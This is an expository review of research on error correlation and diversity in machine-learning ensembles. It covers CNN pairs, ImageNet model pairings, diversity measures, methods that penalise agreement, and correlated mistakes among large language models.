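Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small convolutional networks to classify either the 26 handwritten letters of EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, or the photographs of CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair trained on the same images or on sets with no image in common. Their architectures were the same or differed by one layer, and their random starting weights came from the same distribution or from different ones. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

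The architecture and the distribution of starting weights changed the correlation by only about 0.01. Separate training images lowered it clearly (the last column follows from the correlations and accuracies):

| Task | Training images | Error correlation | Accuracy of one network | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Shared | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.4% |
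| Photographs | Shared | 0.74 | 72.2% | 22.6% |
| Photographs | Separate | 0.66 | 66.2% | 26.1% |

The lower correlation hardly reduced coincident failures on the letters. On the photographs, coincident failures became more common because the networks trained on separate images were less accurate. This loss of accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network trained on only half of the images, to keep the comparison fair. All the networks should then have been about equally accurate. If those with separate images had fewer to learn from, the table understates how much separate data can help.

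Different views of the same object gave much lower correlations. The researchers rotated three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits by a different fixed angle for each of five networks, then flattened each result into an image. The average correlation between the networks' errors was 0.24. Each network alone classified 70% to 82% of the digits correctly, and the five combined classified 89% correctly. At least three of the five were right on 82% of the digits, a figure that would have been 90% if their errors had been independent.

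Gottschalk and colleagues present these views as a stand-in for different sensors. But a computer calculated every view from the same digit, so the experiment is equally good evidence about input transformations that discard information (in this case, depth). The experiment lacks an ensemble of five networks that all used the same angle, and a single network that received the whole three-dimensional digit. The low correlation may also be partly due to the task, since these networks were much less accurate than the ones that read letters.

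### Do random starts lead to the same function?

In the 1990s many researchers expected little from varying the starting weights. The Sheffield group found correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between groups of networks that differed only in their starting weights. In lecture notes on ensembles, Riddle (1999) reported that varying the initial weights did not perform as well as bagging or cross-validated committees, in which each member leaves out a different part of the training data. More recently, the forum post *Different way classifiers can be diverse* predicts that networks trained from different random starts to tell huskies from lions would all learn to distinguish white from yellow-brown.

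In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested the idea on convolutional networks that were 64% to 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, and on larger tasks including ImageNet. They measured how often two networks gave different labels to the same image. Networks saved at different points of one training run mostly agreed, as did variants made by altering one trained network's weights. Networks trained from different random starts disagreed far more, at similar accuracy.

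Fort and colleagues found that changing the order of the training examples also makes trained networks differ, though less than changing the starting weights does. On a graphics processor, even runs with the same starting weights and the same order of examples didn't end with exactly the same predictions.

But disagreeing more than near-copies do is a low bar. Fort and colleagues also worked out how often two networks would disagree if their predictions were unrelated except through the right answer. For two networks of accuracy a and a task with C classes, the rate is

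2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² × (C − 2)/(C − 1),

or about 19% of images for two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes. Random starts stayed below this limit in practice.

Deep networks trained from different random starts learn different functions but still fail on many of the same inputs. The old belief was therefore wrong about their functions but closer to the truth about their errors. The Sheffield figures make individual networks look more similar than they are, because they compare whole groups of networks.

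### When training methods diverge

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made the widest comparison, in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They paired ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with models that differed from it in increasingly fundamental ways. Their main analysis included only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that less accurate models would not distort the result. They measured error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly.

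The table gives one or two models from each category. The error correlations and the "both wrong" column follow from the published accuracies and inconsistencies:

| Second model | Main difference from the first | Error inconsistency | Error correlation | Both wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random start | 8.5% | 0.77 | 19.6% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50, half of some units switched off at random in training | Training settings | 9.7% | 0.74 | 19.6% | 77.1% |
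| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 0.68 | 17.8% | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 0.60 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 0.65 | 17.7% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Training data and objective | 16.9% | 0.54 | 15.6% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN | Training data and objective | 23.0% | 0.37 | 12.7% | 83.4% |

ALIGN learned to match pictures with text and classified the ImageNet photographs without training on their labels. Adding it to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy by about seven points, while adding a second ResNet-50 raised it by about one.

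ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both wrong on 12.7% of images, more than twice the 5.8% expected if their errors were independent, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues go too far in describing the errors of such pairs as uncorrelated. The ranking is also less orderly than the averages suggest, since only two models represent a change of training objective and both fall inside the range for architectures. The models trained on different data usually also differ in architecture and objective, and some learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so their advantage could come partly from the extra information.

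The models also specialised, with CLIP-S better at classes of human-made objects and ResNet-50 better at classes from nature. When only one of the two was right, it tended to be the more confident, so averaging their outputs often gave the right answer. Two ResNet-50s from different random starts showed no such pattern. Different training methods therefore produce more disagreements, and the ensemble gets a larger share of them right.

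Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues have no category for input transformations. Preprocessing probably belongs near the random starts when ranked by accuracy on ordinary photographs. It did no better than additional networks trained on the original images in the ImageNet experiments by Yeo and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues. It ranks higher by error correlation, since edge extraction lowered the correlation on the full CIFAR-10 set from 0.58 to 0.37. The two rankings differ because the edge network loses accuracy.

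### Inputs that defeat every network

No ensemble can be expected to match the label of a mislabeled photograph. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one label, even if it shows several objects, so a sensible answer can count as an error. As an earlier example showed, a few such inputs are enough to keep the error correlation high.

The ImageNet results imply that no more than 8.1% of the test images are impossible for every model to get right. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.8% of the test images. A second ResNet-50 misclassifies 82% of those same images, and ALIGN misclassifies 53%. Meta Pseudo Labels, a much stronger model with 90.2% accuracy, misclassifies only 34% of them, so it and the first ResNet-50 both fail on 8.1% of all test images. These figures don't show how many of that 8.1% are mislabelled and how many are merely difficult.

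Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also counted the images that both models misclassified in three of their pairs. There were 7,154 for the pair with different random starts, 6,246 for the pair with different architectures, and 5,192 for the pair with different training data. These counts are lower than the published accuracies imply for the full test set of 50,000 images, so only the trend is usable. Many inputs that look impossible to classify therefore reflect a weakness shared by networks that learned in similar ways.

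Gottschalk and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the rest. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were and calculated the error correlation within each group. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, errors should be independent among inputs of equal difficulty. In the most uncertain group, the correlation was still between 0.23 and 0.45, so uncertainty is only a rough guide to difficulty.

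The correlation between the two networks' errors was 1 or very close to 1 for the most confident images. Mislabelled images would produce this result, since both networks would confidently give the correct answer and be marked wrong. However, groups of confident images contain few errors, and the correlation is undefined if neither network makes any. Gottschalk and colleagues don't explain how they treated such cases.

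### Similar versions and weaker members

A new transformation helps little if its effect resembles that of one already in the ensemble. This is probably why additional digit widths stopped helping Cireşan and colleagues after the seventh version of the data. Gains also slowed on the three-dimensional digits. With ordinary training, a second view raised accuracy from 70% to 82%, but the next three views together added only seven points. Part of this slowdown comes from averaging itself, since Tumer and Ghosh's formula limits how much averaging can reduce error when the members' errors stay correlated.

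Averaging a strong model with a weaker one can also reduce accuracy. Averaging ResNet-50 with Meta Pseudo Labels gives 89.0% accuracy, which is lower than Meta Pseudo Labels alone, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.46. ResNet-50 contributes too little to justify getting half of the weight.

Weak members don't always harm an ensemble, though. Adding a version of CLIP with 63% accuracy to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76% to about 78%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also started from a model with 82.9% accuracy, added only models below 78%, and reached 86.7%. On the full CIFAR-10 set, however, a Sobel network only 5.5 points weaker than its partner was a worse addition than another standard network.

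The likely reason is that CLIP had learned from images that ResNet-50 was never trained on, which gave it information that ResNet-50 lacked. A network trained on edges receives only part of the information the standard network receives, so it can be right where the standard network is wrong only by learning to use that part better. This makes input transformations a rather inefficient source of diversity when training data are plentiful.

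### Why a diversity score does not predict accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether one can choose a good ensemble by measuring the diversity of many candidates and picking the highest score. They used ten measures that researchers had proposed. Four of these, including the error correlation, compare classifiers in pairs, and the other six describe the whole ensemble.

In simulations where every pair of classifiers was about equally dependent, all ten measures predicted the benefit of voting very well. Then Kuncheva and Whitaker dropped that restriction. They listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs. Here is one of them:

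| Classifiers that are right | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| All three | 7 |
| Exactly two | 10 |
| Exactly one | 13 |
| None | 0 |

The average error correlation is −0.06, slightly better than independence, and the three members are never all wrong on the same input. But the vote is right on only 17 inputs, fewer than any single member, because most of the errors fall two to an input, which is enough to lose the vote. With the same 36 errors, the vote could be right on as many as 27 inputs, if 27 inputs had one error each and the other three had three each, or on as few as 12, if 18 inputs had two errors each.

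Results with real classifiers were more discouraging still. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 ensembles of three simple classifiers to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours. They transformed the inputs by dropping features, so that each classifier received a different subset of ten measurements. They ranked the ensembles by diversity and by how much the vote improved on the ensemble's best member. The rank correlations between the two, ignoring sign, were between 0.17 and 0.38, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched.

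In one later experiment, with neural networks trained on random resamples of speech data, the share of inputs that two classifiers both got wrong had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the accuracy of the vote. This share rises when members become less accurate as well as when they become more alike, so it predicts the vote's accuracy partly because it already reflects how accurate the members are.

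Ordinary agreement between members has the opposite problem. *Neural Network Ensembles* gives a bound that connects the two. Let t be the average correlation between the members' labels and the true labels, and let s be the average correlation between the labels of two members. For N members,

t² ≤ ((N − 1)s + 1)/N.

When five members classify examples from two equally common classes and their labels are uncorrelated (s = 0), t is at most 0.45 and their average accuracy is at most about 72%. An average accuracy of 95% requires a t of 0.9, which in turn requires an s of at least 0.76. Accurate members must agree most of the time because there is only one right answer, so a high s, like a high kappa, is not a sign of shared errors.

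*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for several common measures of error, an ensemble's expected error equals a bias term plus a variance term minus a diversity term. More diversity lowers the error if the other two terms stay the same. Maximising diversity is still the wrong aim, because a change that increases it usually changes the other terms too.

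More diversity can accompany a larger combined error if the average error rises by more than the diversity does. Suppose two forecasts of a quantity whose true value is 10 are 8 and 12. Their squared errors average 4, and their diversity, the average squared distance from their own mean, is also 4, so the squared error of the mean is 4 − 4 = 0. If the forecasts are instead 8 and 14, the diversity rises to 9 but the average error rises to 10, so the squared error of the mean is 1. Wood and colleagues find that this subtraction does not apply to right-or-wrong scoring, where the effect of diversity depends on how the true labels are distributed.

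### Forcing strong networks to disagree

Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train networks directly to make independent errors. Whenever one network chose a wrong label, an additional penalty discouraged its partner from giving that label a high probability. The partner could avoid the penalty by choosing the right label or a different wrong one, so the method targets identical mistakes more than cases where both networks are wrong on the same input.

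A mild penalty helped two networks on the EMNIST letters. Their correlation fell to about 0.5, each became slightly less accurate, and their combined accuracy rose by almost one point from 93.5%. With a very strong penalty the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. The results for five networks were worse:

| Strength of the penalty | Average error correlation | Accuracy of the members | Accuracy of all five combined | At least three of five right |
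|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 85% to 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 39% to 91% | 90% | 64% |

Under the strongest penalty, one network stayed good and the other four got worse. On the three-dimensional digits, where the networks already had different inputs, the penalty lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 but did not improve accuracy. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation itself. The correlation became negative, but the ensemble improved even less than with the first penalty.

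In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of encouraging networks to disagree depends on how strong the networks are. They trained 574 ensembles with four methods of encouraging or discouraging disagreement. Encouraging it improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of larger networks, such as ResNet-18, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.5% accuracy, while ensembles trained with two levels of encouragement reached 71.1% and 70.2%. Discouraging disagreement left 74% of the ensembles of larger networks as good or better.

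Their explanation starts from confident, correct answers. If two networks both give the right label a probability of 99%, making them disagree means making at least one less confident, because neither can go much higher. If one falls to 59%, the average falls to 79%, so the pair is more diverse but its combined answer is worse. A pair that is often unsure or wrong has more to gain, since a change may move one of the networks towards the right label.

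Ideally, training would create disagreement only where the ensemble would otherwise be wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which answers were wrong. Abe and colleagues found that encouraging disagreement mostly affected test images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Strong classifiers are right on most inputs, so most of the new disagreement damages correct answers. Two other results fit this account. Large networks that predict unbounded quantities instead of labels can benefit from encouraging disagreement, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Networks trained to be less confident are harmed less by it.

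*Neural Network Ensembles* presents the main contrary view. It recommends explicitly encouraging diversity and reports error rates two to six times lower than those of the individual networks. That comparison overstates the effect of the extra diversity because it includes the ordinary benefit of combining networks, but the paper also reports gains over ensembles trained in the usual way. Abe and colleagues, however, provide better evidence for large classifiers because they varied how strongly the networks were pushed to disagree, across several architectures and data sets, and always compared the result with an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

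None of their methods changed the input, so the result may not apply to preprocessing, but the same mechanism probably operates there. A network given only edges will have low confidence on many photographs that a standard network classifies confidently and correctly. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern in random forests, where trees that lack some of the features disagree mostly on inputs that the forest would have classified correctly anyway.

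Diversity can also come without loss of accuracy, for example from mixing architectures that perform equally well. Abe and colleagues compared over 1,000 ensembles of four networks and found that mixed ensembles did slightly better than unmixed ones whose members had the same average performance. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. The seven-point gain from pairing ResNet-50 with ALIGN is compatible with this, since a version of ALIGN with a classifier fitted to ImageNet reached 84.7% alone, more than the pair's 83.4%. It is usually better to get a stronger model first, if one is available, and then look for a partner that differs from it but is similarly strong.

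### Large language models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models make poor partners of this kind, even when rival companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% in another, about double the chance level or more. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models.

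More accurate models agreed more in their errors, perhaps because they have already solved the questions on which weaker models fail for varied reasons. The questions they still get wrong may be faulty or contain common traps. The best models could also be learning from increasingly similar data, and agreement rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. If the three make errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of the squared error. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters. At that level, averaging three people's forecasts would remove roughly half of the squared error.

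That contrast is probably too strong. An unpredictable event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so even perfect forecasters would have highly correlated errors on questions about coin tosses. The human figures come from other studies, whose questions may have been more predictable. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, whatever causes the correlations, they support the paper's practical conclusion that asking all three adds little to asking one.

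*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful measure on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It takes five answers per question from each model and compares two models using all 25 pairs of their answers. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts those in which both models give the same wrong answer. It then calculates how many such matches to expect by chance, using the other models' errors to estimate how often two wrong answers coincide on each question.

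This baseline separates the errors particular to two models from errors on inputs that nearly every model gets wrong. That correction is right for studying why models resemble each other. But both kinds of shared error harm a vote equally, so the uncorrected rate is the better measure for choosing models for an ensemble.
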